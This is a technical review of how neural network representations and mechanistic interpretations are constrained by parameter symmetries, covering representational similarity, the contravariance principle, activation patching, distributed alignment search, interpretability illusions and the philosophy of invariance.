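With enough extra units, the same construction can imitate almost any geometry. Theiss and colleagues take a reference similarity matrix, which could come from another network or from brain recordings, and ask how strongly a network's dot products can correlate with it while the network's function stays fixed. For ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations widens with every extra unit until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function.

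For some sets of inputs, the limiting range is the widest possible, from −1 to 1. This happens when the P input vectors are linearly independent after a 1 is appended to each to account for the bias. For any function and any reference, some networks that compute the function then have a correlation with the reference arbitrarily close to 1, and others have one arbitrarily close to −1. Inputs that contain n numbers each usually meet this condition if P is at most n + 1. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, so a set of 10,000 such photographs would normally qualify.

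The proof explains how many extra units are enough:

1. Because the inputs are linearly independent, some choice of incoming weights makes a unit active for just two of them, with equal strength. This unit raises the dot product of that pair and affects no other pair.
2. Add one such unit for each pair, with zero outgoing weight, and scale it to match the reference. Correlation ignores a constant added to every entry, so the pair with the lowest reference value needs no unit.
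3. Shrink the activations of the original units until they barely affect the dot products, and enlarge their outgoing weights to compensate.

P inputs form P(P − 1)/2 pairs, so P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the smallest number that can compute the function are enough. For 10 inputs, that is 45 − 1 = 44 extra units. To get a correlation near −1, the construction uses the reference with its signs reversed.

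The number of units grows quickly, reaching 499,499 for 1,000 inputs, far wider than any ordinary layer. But some references need far fewer. If the reference comes from a network with L hidden units and the same nonlinearity, L extra units are enough, and the inputs don't have to be linearly independent.

If the inputs depend on one another, some geometries may be impossible. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a single number as input and is tested on −1, 0 and 1. A ReLU unit that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0. The dot product between the representations of the two outer inputs therefore can't exceed the average of their dot products with the middle one. As a result, no ReLU network, whatever function it computes, can have a geometry that correlates positively with a reference in which the outer inputs are similar to each other and unrelated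 to the middle one.

The theorem describes extreme cases, and milder changes have smaller effects. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) tracked how the representations of ten small networks moved during training. Rescaling the 32 hidden units by factors between 0.5 and 2 shortened the average path by 5% and the distance from start to end by 7%. The ratio of path length to that distance, which measures how winding the path is, rose by only 2.4%, partly because both lengths had fallen. Small shifts can still matter if a decision depends on the measurement. Karasan reports that differences between exactly equivalent versions of a model can change later classifications.

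### The network with the smallest weights

Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which the geometry becomes unique. They consider the networks of a given width in an orbit and choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, including the biases of the hidden units.

Auxiliary units add to this sum without contributing to the function, so their weights must all be zero. If one unit carries an essential feature, and its incoming and outgoing weights have lengths a and b, the function fixes the product ab = ‖β‖. The sum of squares is again smallest when a = b. The feature's weight in the similarity matrix, a², then equals ‖β‖, so each feature contributes to the geometry in proportion to how strongly it bends the output.

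In the difference network for XOR, the squared weights add up to 9, and adding the tripled extra unit raises the sum to 36. The minimum sum is 7.46, where the extra unit's weights are zero and the correlation with the sum network is again −0.03. This holds at any width of two or more. Each of the six XOR solutions has a unique smallest-weight geometry.

Other functions don't fix the network's internal geometry. The tent function rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A network can compute it as ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), or as the same formula with −x in place of x. Suitably scaled, both versions have the smallest possible weights. But the hidden activations are all zero for inputs below −1 in the first version and for inputs above 1 in the second.

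Two conditions rule out such cases for ReLU networks. First, the essential features must be able to reproduce the whole function at the given width without any auxiliary units. Second, the matrices βwᵀ, one for each boundary, must be linearly independent, where w is the incoming weight vector (with bias) scaled to length 1. The tent function fails the second condition because its matrices, (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1), add up to zero.

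The rule is also a choice. If we minimize squared activations plus squared outgoing weights, as robustness to weight noise requires in linear networks, we may get a different geometry, or none at all because the sum has no minimum. For example, a unit computing ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, so the sum keeps falling as its incoming weights grow and its outgoing weight shrinks.

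These results concern a single hidden layer and the symmetries in the catalogue. Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved that a catalogue of this kind is complete in certain cases where one network learns to copy another, but nobody has shown this for networks in general. Deep networks also have additional freedom across layers. Any missing symmetries could only widen the range of geometries compatible with a function, so the limit theorem would still hold. The uniqueness result could fail, however, because an equivalent network outside the catalogue might have smaller weights and a different geometry.

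### Why hard tasks might force networks to agree

Separately trained image classifiers often resemble one another and the brain's visual system, and in many studies the classifiers that perform better resemble the brain more. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins suggested an explanation they call the contravariance principle. According to this principle, a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so the solutions must be more alike.

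*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answers that the other lacks. It proves that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. For example, if two layers contain the same information about a pet's breed, they also contain the same information about whether it is a cat or a dog. The most detailed task is reconstructing the input, so layers that are similar for that task are similar for every task whose answers depend only on the input.

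Almudévar and Ortega's definition concerns what later layers could compute from a representation, not what they do compute, so it doesn't contradict the finding that networks with identical representations can compute different functions. The definition also doesn't depend on how a layer arranges its information, so it doesn't restrict the geometry.

*Contravariance Theory*, a 2026 paper by Yamins and Aran Nayebi, also proposes an explanation for the arrangement. In its terms, two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's weighted sums into the other's. They are strongly aligned if every unit has a counterpart in the other network that differs only in scale.

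The first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units that the task uses in the earlier layer are strongly aligned. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its boundary and the next layer uses its output. Such a unit puts a bend in the next layer's weighted sums that no linear map can remove. If the two networks are weakly aligned at the next layer, the other network must have a bend in the same place, which requires a matching unit. For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than 700 used units in that layer, at least 70% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network.

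A second theorem works backwards from the output of two minimal networks, which roughly means networks with no redundant units in any layer. If their last layers align even weakly, the layers just before them must align strongly, and the same argument repeats back towards the input. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of weights, but training doesn't pick weights uniformly from that space, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions.

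Real networks agree only approximately. In that case, the share of units in layer r that have a counterpart with an accuracy of at least θ is no less than

1 − e²(L₁L₂…)²/((1 − θ)²d),

where e is the mismatch at the last layer, d is the number of units in layer r, and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow over one step backwards. With L = 2 at each of five steps, the squared mismatch counts 1,024 times over. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these constants for any standard architecture, so it isn't yet clear whether the bound guarantees anything for real networks.

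The experimental evidence is mixed. Imran Thobani and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different random weights. The networks' activations were close to linear transformations of one another before each nonlinearity, but much less so after it. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this as the pattern their theory would produce. But the theory also predicts that, among networks that perform well, linear regression should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA, and Yiqing Bo and colleagues found the reverse. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many of the networks in that study had random filters and performed poorly. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison using only networks that perform well.

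### Which assumptions reconcile the two results

Theiss and colleagues object that a task's difficulty doesn't limit the network's width. If developers build larger networks for harder tasks, those networks also have more room for auxiliary and duplicated features, so their solutions don't have to become more alike.

The two sets of theorems are nevertheless compatible. The construction that imitates any geometry requires units that aren't needed to compute the function, and *Contravariance Theory* excludes them by assuming minimality. Yamins and Nayebi accept that such units can dominate RSA and CKA scores in non-minimal networks, and describe ways to remove the units' contribution before comparing networks.

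Strong alignment also allows matching units to differ in scale, so it doesn't fix the dot products. Two minimal ReLU networks can have perfectly matched units and a CKA of only 0.71. Minimality rules out addition and duplication, but fixing the scale requires a further rule, such as choosing the smallest weights.

The XOR networks test how much task difficulty matters. Each has only two units, but they still solve the task in different ways because four inputs do little to constrain the solution. The contravariance principle predicts this variety for easy tasks.

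### What the outputs fix in the last layer

Weaker assumptions are enough to constrain the final representation of a classifier or language model. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if two models have identical output probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their final representations, as long as the representations and the unembedding differences span every dimension.

This condition excludes the same operations as minimality does. Adding a unit with no outgoing weights leaves one dimension outside the span of the unembedding differences, and duplicating a unit leaves one outside the span of the representations. The condition still allows scaling, because scaling is an invertible linear map, so the probabilities don't fix the geometry.

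For models that agree only approximately, Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − D²/(mμ),

where D² is the average squared difference between the models' logits (after centring), m is the number of dimensions, and μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of their m main directions. With m = 50, μ = 0.1 and D² = 1, mean CCA is at least 0.8. With μ = 0.01 the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing.

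Standard training controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a much weaker guarantee than controlling D². If no label has a probability below τ, D² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 0.00001 or less, so this factor is at least 53 million.

The difference appears in practice during distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimize the divergence from the teacher and others to minimize the squared difference in logits.

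| Dataset | Student accuracy, divergence | Student accuracy, logits | Mean CCA with teacher, divergence | Mean CCA with teacher, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 labels | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| Photographs, 100 labels | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Birds, 33 labels | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

The bird images also had labels for attributes such as the colour of the crest. A linear probe identified the right attribute from the teacher's final representation 92% of the time. The figure was 72% for students trained on logits and 6% for students trained on the divergence, compared with 3% for guessing. All the students recognized the birds about equally well. Finding a concept in the teacher therefore doesn't guarantee that an equally accurate student also represents it linearly.

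The theory also requires more labels than dimensions. Most language models meet this requirement, but many image classifiers don't. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested distillation on language models.

### Are trained networks close to minimal?

How much of the possible variation occurs in practice depends on how close training comes to a minimal network with small weights. Weight decay pushes training toward such a network because it penalizes auxiliary units and balances the scales of the others. Starting from small weights may help too. Braun and colleagues started their digit classifier this way, and its similarity matrix clearly reflected the ten classes before they altered it.

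Yamins and Nayebi argue that tasks probably require a moderate or large share of the units in real networks. A standard vision transformer has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP layer, which is not many for the variety of images it must handle, and language models keep improving as they grow, so they seem to use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, because an improvement shows that a larger model uses some of its additional units, but not that it uses most of them.

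Raghu and colleagues reduced a 512-unit layer to 25 directions, which suggests considerable redundancy. But 25 units would not necessarily have been enough, because each direction combines the activations of many units, and the network may need all those units to compute it.

Yamins and Nayebi don't report a measured value for any network, but they suggest estimating one by pruning units or by retraining networks with narrower layers. Retraining is the more direct test because their measure of difficulty depends on the best network of a given design, not the one that training happened to produce. If a network with half as many units in a layer reaches the same loss, the task didn't require the other half.

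## What interventions reveal and what they leave undetermined

A network's outputs leave much of its internal geometry undetermined, so researchers look for stronger evidence by changing something inside the network and observing the effect. This can distinguish two networks that compute the same function. But researchers must choose which activation to change and what value to give it, and both choices can depend on the arbitrary scale or coordinates of the weights.

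### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output changes, the component was affecting it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one input to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores the activation of one component for this sentence, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the normal one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. A patch can cover a whole layer, one unit or a subspace. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, patching from input A into input B changes the activation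 h_B to

h_B + VVᵀ(h_A − h_B),

which takes the part inside the subspace from A and keeps the rest of B.

Steering adds a vector to an activation. The vector can be, for example, the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm. The researcher pairs each variable of the algorithm with some part of the network and checks whether corresponding changes to the two have the same effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the part of the network by training:

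1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm should occupy.
2. Multiply the layer's activations by an invertible matrix W, and assign a block of the new coordinates to each variable.
3. Copy one variable's block from one input to another, multiply by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Adjust W, keeping the network's own weights fixed, until the network's output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

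The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on new inputs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

### Which results survive a parameter symmetry

The ReLU unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2 is equivalent to one with incoming weight 20 and outgoing weight 0.1. The table shows what each version contributes to the output when the input is 3.

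| Intervention on the unit | Weights 1 and 2 | Weights 20 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Set the activation to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the activation from the input 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Set the activation to 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Add 1 to the activation | 8 | 6.1 |

Zeroing the unit has the same effect after rescaling because zero is the same at every scale. Patching also has the same effect because the copied activation comes from the same network and already has the right scale. Steering by a fixed amount has a different effect, since the second version needs an addition of 20 to match an addition of 1 in the first. A steering vector computed from the network's own activations scales with them, but normalizing it to length 1 removes that scaling.

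For some nonlinearities, setting a unit's activation to 0 can have different effects in equivalent versions of the same network. For example, a sigmoid unit with activation s can be replaced by one with activation 1 − s if the next layer's weights and biases are adjusted to compensate. Setting the activation to 0 in one version therefore has the same effect as setting it to 1 in the other. Replacing the activation with its average gives the same output in both.

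A transformer's residual stream can be rotated if the surrounding weights compensate, so patching a single coordinate gives an arbitrary result. With the earlier activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) and a unit with input weights (1, 2), copying the first coordinate of (4, 3) into (3, 4) gives (4, 4) and raises the unit's sum from 11 to 12. In the rotated network, the activations are (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4) and the weights are (2.2, 0.4). Copying the first coordinate now gives (4.8, 0) and lowers the sum from 11 to 10.56. If the researcher instead patches along the direction (1, 0) and rotates that direction with the stream, to (0.6, −0.8), the patched activation is (5.6, −0.8) and the sum is again 12.

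The same holds for any subspace under any rotation. Other invertible maps complicate this because a subspace patch leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged, and stretching an axis changes which directions are perpendicular. Many versions of DAS restrict W to rotations and reflections, so their best possible score is the same for every rotated copy of the residual stream but may differ between two equivalent versions of a ReLU layer. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines DAS with any invertible W, which avoids this difference. If a symmetry multiplies the activations by G, then WG⁻¹ does in the new network exactly what W did in the old one.

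### One function, several causal structures

Consider a network with three hidden units:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(x + 1) − 5 ReLU(x + 1).

The last two units cancel for every input, so the network computes 2 ReLU(x), the same function as a network with only the first unit. At x = 1 the activations are 1, 2 and 2, and the units contribute 2, 10 and −10 to the output.

| Units removed | Output at x = 1 |
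|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 |
| ReLU(x + 1) with readout +5 | −8 |
| ReLU(x + 1) with readout −5 | 12 |
| Both ReLU(x + 1) units | 2 |

No ablation of the one-unit network can give −8 or 12. Two networks can therefore agree on every input and still respond differently to interventions, so the function a network computes does not determine its causal structure.

Researchers often score a unit's importance by how much the output changes when they remove that unit alone. The scores here are 2, 10 and 10, so the two units that are unnecessary for the function score five times as high as the necessary one. With readouts of 500 and −500, those two would score 1,000 each, and the function would still be the same. Duplication lowers the scores instead. If ten copies with readout 0.2 replace the first unit, each scores only 0.2, and a researcher who ignores scores below 0.5 would ignore all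 ten, although together they produce the whole output.

Reordering or rescaling units does not affect these scores, but adding or duplicating units can change them. The scores correctly predict what happens if one unit fails, which is useful for pruning or editing single units. They do not measure how much the function depends on a unit. Averaging a unit's effect over different orders of removal would not help in this example, because the output is a plain sum and a unit's contribution does not depend on which others are missing.

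Removing units in groups helps. If we group the units by the input at which they switch on, their readouts sum to 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = −1, which are the invariant totals β from the previous section. This is harder in trained networks, because cancellation may be only approximate and may involve units that switch on at different inputs. Testing every group is infeasible, since even 50 units have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

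### Activations that no input produces

The cancelling units always have equal activations when the network runs normally. Removing one of them at x = 1 leaves the activations (1, 2, 0), which no input can produce, and the network outputs 12 in response.

Grant and colleagues show that patching often moves activations outside the region they normally fill. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies at distance r to the right of the centre, and another lies at distance r above it. Combining the first coordinate of the right-hand activation with the second coordinate of the upper one gives a point at distance √2 × r from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that repeatedly patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside a region of almost any shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In the residual stream,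 even that exception depends on the choice of coordinates, because a rotation can tilt the box.

They also tested three popular methods on real models: patching along an average difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. Each method produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from one another.

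Some departures are harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the change doesn't affect anything later in the network. Removing both cancelling units also leaves the output unchanged, although no input produces the activations (1, 0, 0) either. A departure is harmful if it activates a path that the network doesn't normally use. The output may then confirm a researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason, or the intervention may change behaviour that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that has no effect on the output can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

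Their proposed remedy adds a term to the alignment's training objective that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced departures from natural activations without making the interventions less accurate. On small artificial tasks, a version that constrains only the causally relevant dimensions made the alignment more accurate on unfamiliar interventions. They present the remedy as a first step. It minimizes all departures, including harmless ones, because nobody has a general way to identify the harmful ones in advance.

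### Patching through a normally inactive path

Makelov and colleagues describe a harmful case. Their smallest example is a linear network that turns an input x into three hidden activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. Unit 1 has no effect on the output and unit 2 is always zero, so the output appears to come entirely from unit 3. Copying unit 3's activation from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected.

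But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve unit 3, has the same effect. The hidden activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two inputs differ in unit 1, and the patch adds part of that difference to unit 2, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the direction combines a part disconnected from the output with one that is normally dormant.

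They point out that these labels are artificial in the small network, since rotating its hidden layer can give the "illusory" direction the role of unit 3. The map that sends (h₁, h₂, h₃) to ((h₁ + h₃)/2, (h₃ − h₁)/2, h₁ + 2h₂) even leaves every weight of this network unchanged while turning the patch of unit 3 into the patch of the illusory direction. So no test that respects the symmetries of a linear layer could count one patch as genuine and the other as an illusion.

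Their evidence from GPT-2 Small does not have this weakness, because the hidden units of its MLP layers pass through a nonlinearity that doesn't allow such maps. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct completion is the name that appears only once, here Mary. Earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

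Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this position, once in the MLP's hidden units and once in the residual stream. They measured the model's preference for the correct name as a difference in logits, then calculated how much each patch reduced it. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed to the other name |
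|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main reading heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part that the output weights ignore is removed, even though that part has no effect on its own. The direction in the residual stream loses little of its effect. In another test, DAS was run on an MLP with random weights in the same place and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. A successful patch in this layer is therefore weak evidence about what the layer learned. The researchers expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components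 communicating through the residual stream.

The same problem may affect fact editing. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole layer had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues show that, in many layers, a popular method for rewriting facts in a model's weights is nearly equivalent to patching one direction in this way. This would explain why the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Peter Hase and colleagues found.

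### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may lie partly along them too. In the small network, removing the ignored part of unit 3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so even unit 3 would count as an illusion.

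The calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Scaling it to length 1 makes the patch output 5, rather than making the problem worse as they claim. The illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because the network has a single output and so its output weights respond to only one hidden direction. The test therefore can't distinguish between any two directions in this network, and the example supports neither side.

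Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They interpret the 4.2% of predictions that changed as a failure to find anything, since DAS had reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They also point out that the other measure can be misleading. If a model's probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference has halved but its behaviour has not changed. But GPT-2's normal preference is much stronger than that, at about 33 to 1. Reducing it by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal like this, so we shouldn't expect any one of them to change the prediction.

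For the factual recall task, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of examples. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only return the other example's answer, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones. This criticism doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS in the residual stream, where no later component can bypass the patch, and checking which components write to and read from the direction it finds. They concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful directions that normally cancel, like the units with readouts +5 and −5, but consider this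 unlikely because the directions appear even with random weights.

A patch can also fail to change behaviour when the structure it targets is useful. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?". The model represents the numbers partly as positions on circles. Training the model to make these circles more regular, without training on its answers, raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. But copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%, no more than patching a random subspace did. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The training had evidently changed more than the circles, so neither the gain from training nor the failed patch would show on its own what the circles contribute.

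### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses a linear map to connect the network to the algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it perfectly, under five conditions:

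- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because every input has its own activations, the map can in principle identify the input and rearrange the activations so that each swap produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so they also tried to find one.

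In one task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that first checks each pair for equality fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the results of those checks are no longer available there. The score was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were nonlinear, but a nonlinear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

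The name task gave a more extreme result. On Pythia language models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. These models couldn't do the task, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map was almost perfect from the start. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

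The nonlinear map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that testing on new names could be a safeguard. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should play a central part in causal abstraction. They also suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be.

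Parameter symmetries suggest one non-arbitrary limit, which is to allow only maps that can merge into the surrounding weights. A rotation of the residual stream can do this, so a variable that DAS finds with a rotation is a block of coordinates in an equivalent network. A nonlinear map generally can't, and may perform part of the computation itself. But this limit may be too strict, because in a ReLU layer it would allow only single units or sets of units, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly.

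### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests if a researcher checked every possible explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, this time with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts that reproduce its behaviour on their own.

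The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with their activations, for a total of 45,543 interpretations across all circuits. A search in the other direction started from two algorithms, one combining "A or B" with "not both" and the other combining "A without B" with "B without A". Both fitted the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 different ways altogether.

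Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. These counts are lower bounds because this search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

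Parameter symmetries don't explain this variety, since all the explanations concern one network with fixed weights. Reordering or rescaling its units would change how a researcher labels the circuits but not how many there are. The simplicity of the task is a more likely cause. XOR has only four distinct inputs (apart from added noise), which leaves a lot of freedom in how to interpret each unit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to four. A realistic task may therefore rule out many more explanations, but a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

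Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. Under the stricter criteria they suggest, an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, and a researcher who leaves out a component should have causal evidence that it doesn't matter. Another option is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts or controls the network's behaviour.

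### Comparing interpretations without naming them

If a single network has thousands of valid explanations, we can't easily tell whether two networks work the same way by explaining each and comparing the results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tries to answer this question without explaining either network. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

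The method creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks repeatedly whether a network's representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, using a measure based on linear maps. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if each is closer half the time, because the representations then provide no evidence that the two networks' interpretations differ.

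Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01.

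Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit on the name task and Pythia models share a different one. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva suggest that a researcher could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

The test on hand-written networks is stronger evidence than the test on model families. Models in one family share training data and many design choices, which could make their representations similar whether or not they use the same algorithm. Because the similarity measure is based on linear maps, the scores should not depend on how each network's activations are rotated or scaled. But the method requires a circuit to determine which components it may alter, and Méloux and colleagues report that a network can have many circuits.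 Researchers who start from different circuits could generate different variants and get different scores.

### Matching the claim to the intervention

Many of these disputes involve claims stronger than the intervention supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state three things: the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. If changing activations in one layer makes a model refuse a request, then the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Further evidence would be needed to show that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

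Explanations that fit the evidence equally well may still have something definite in common. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some of those concepts. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale, the same ambiguity that the units of a ReLU layer have. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them, however much data there is.

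Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the shortest of the remaining explanations that describes each part of the network accurately enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. To find shorter explanations, they first restructure the network into simpler parts that compute the same function.

For the network with the cancelling pair, the simplest such restructuring is 2 ReLU(x). This is the best short description of what the network computes, but we can't use it to predict that removing one unit changes the output from 2 to 12. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by letting the researcher measure accuracy on interventions as well as natural inputs. An explanation that must be accurate for single-unit ablations has to include the pair.

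## Which quantities should count as mechanistically real

A ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be changed from 1 and 2 to 20 and 0.1 without affecting the network's output. The unit's scale can still be read from the weight file, so we need an argument to conclude that it is not really part of how the network works. Physicists have long used such an argument, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is sound.

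### The argument from invariance

Applied to networks, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a transformation preserves everything that matters about a network, the original and transformed weights are two descriptions of one mechanism.
2. A quantity that differs between two descriptions of one mechanism belongs to the description, not to the mechanism.
3. So only quantities that stay the same under every such transformation are mechanistically real.

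If only the outputs matter, the numbering and scale of units are not mechanistically real. The product of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights stays the same under rescaling, but invariance alone does not prove that a quantity is real.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003), the idea starts from the symmetries of space and time, where the laws of physics are objective because they are the same for all observers. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in 1952 that "objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms". The automorphisms here are the transformations that preserve the structure of spacetime. Talal Debs and Michael Redhead use the name "invariantism" for the view that invariance is necessary and sufficient for objectivity.

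*Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation* (Møller-Nielsen, 2016) discusses a standard example from Newton's theory of gravity. Adding the same constant velocity to every particle in the universe turns one possible history into another. Distances and relative velocities stay the same, absolute velocities change, and no experiment can detect the difference. The argument implies that absolute velocity is not real. Physicists can restate Newton's theory in a spacetime with absolute acceleration but no absolute velocity.

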